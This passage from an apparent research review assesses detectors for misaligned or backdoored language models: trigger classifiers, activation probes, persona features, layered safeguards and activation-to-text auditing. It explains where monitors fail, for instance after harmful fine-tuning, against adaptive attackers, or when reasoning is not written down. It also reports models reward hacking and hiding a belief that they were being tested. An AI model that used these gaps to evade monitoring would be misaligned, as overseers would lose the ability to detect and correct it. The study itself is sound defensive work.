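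The classifier did better in most models, but its highest AUROC was only 0.81. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 14% of triggered prompts at a threshold that flags 1% of clean ones.

The best single feature did better than the classifier in five of the six models, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor would first have to know which feature to watch. The weight-based direction has a similar problem. Its score of 0.25 in Gemma-3-12B means clean prompts usually scored higher than triggered ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.75, but the defender would need examples of the unknown trigger to know to reverse them.

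### Personas and differences between versions

OpenAI's toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned fine-tuned models from aligned ones, so it is a good test of whether a model as a whole is misaligned. That doesn't show that the feature can identify individual bad answers in ordinary use. An aligned model might also activate it while helping a novelist write a villain.

A persona detector might also miss some kinds of misalignment. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had so little in common that a detector built from one could miss the other.

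An auditor who compares a model with an earlier version doesn't have to decide in advance what misalignment looks like. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They did this for models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits learned from seemingly unrelated data, and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If so, an auditor could often interpret a changed neuron from what it did before fine-tuning.

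This method requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the auditor has to judge which differences matter. Doing this is more practical for a few models awaiting release than for thousands of requests.

### When the weights change

Detectors that rely on a model's internal representation of harm may stop working when a route changes the model's weights. The probes that Leong and colleagues took from the original Llama-2 model stopped working after explicit harmful fine-tuning. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, this kind of fine-tuning rotated the harm direction by 54.4° on average.

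A rotation of that size leaves 58% of the signal along the original direction, if nothing else changes. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if a probe on that direction originally caught 90% of harmful requests and flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would now catch about 41% at the same false-alarm rate. Its AUROC would fall only from 0.995 to 0.93, so a probe can keep a high AUROC while missing many more harmful requests.

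Refitting the probe may solve this problem. The Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models in Schwarz's experiments were public versions with refusal removed, and probes fitted to them still scored 0.998 and 0.999 on the broad test. Probes could therefore still detect harm after refusal ablation, though Schwarz did not test whether a probe fitted to the original models would work on these versions.

A company that sells fine-tuning through its own service can refit its detectors to every new version of a model. It can't do this once people download the weights, because they can change the model and run it without the detectors.

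### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with $t$ = 90% and $f$ = 1% catches 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or 8%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

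Schwarz's results suggest that the false positive rate may be higher than 1% for some users. If 1,000 of the harmless requests resembled those in the main set of matched pairs, the difference-in-means probes would flag about 690 to 990 of them, and the probes trained on more varied data would flag about 130 to 260. Security researchers and content moderators would be especially likely to send such requests.

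The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. A false-alarm rate of 1% might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the request to a second check, which would then process 1,089 requests instead of 100,000. The same rate is much harder to justify if every alarm blocks a user.

### Combining detectors

No detector has been shown to cover every route, so the obvious alternative is to use several. Each one adds coverage but also adds false alarms. For example, five detectors that each flag a different 1% of harmless requests would together flag 5%.

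How much two detectors gain from each other depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two safeguards both miss an attack. If they miss it with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

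The same formula works for false alarms. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which two detectors each catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Correlation of errors | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | – | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Either detector fires | 0 | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
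| Either detector fires | 0.5 | 95 | 1,494 | 6% |
| Both detectors fire | 0 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both detectors fire | 0.5 | 86 | 504 | 14% |

Requiring both detectors to fire removes nearly all false alarms if their errors are independent, but far fewer if the errors are correlated. The rule also works only for routes that both detectors can detect. A trigger detector and a persona detector would rarely fire together, so combining them to cover more routes means accepting an alarm from either.

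Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a combination of seven safeguards, including a text classifier and two activation probes, mainly on the older model Vicuna-7B. Based on separate measurements of each safeguard, the full combination should have wrongly refused 60% of the harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. This may be because some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches the next one.

The safeguards also tended to fail on the same harmful requests. In pairs of safeguards that did not include the text classifier, differences in how easily the undefended model answered each request explained 71% of this association. Safeguards that work in quite different ways can therefore fail together because some requests are easier to get answered.

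Attackers who adapt to a single probe can defeat it.

### What developers use now

Most monitoring in use today seems to rely on text. Typically, one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Such a monitor can catch harm from any route if the harm shows in the text, but it may miss what a model computes without writing it down.

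Developers have also begun to use activation probes. Mitra's survey of earlier work mentions a reported deployment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its task. Goodfire reports that the probes work in real time and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

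Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will be correct in 99% of its alarms. The same detection and false alarm rates can therefore be very useful for a common problem but produce mostly false alarms for a rare one, such as a backdoor trigger.

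Another approach translates activations into text. Anthropic's version, described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reduces the average error

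$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

so the description has to preserve information about the activation. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This method does not need a direction or label for each route, so a description could in principle reveal a problem that nobody had built a detector for. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped Anthropic find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not mention it. They also helped automated auditors find the cause of misbehaviour in a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to its training data.

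The main weakness is that the descriptions can contain false details. They usually get the theme right, but might name a particular king when the text only mentions the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens and check their conclusions with other methods. Investigators can do this during an audit, but a monitor that must act immediately has less opportunity.

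Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey warns that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.
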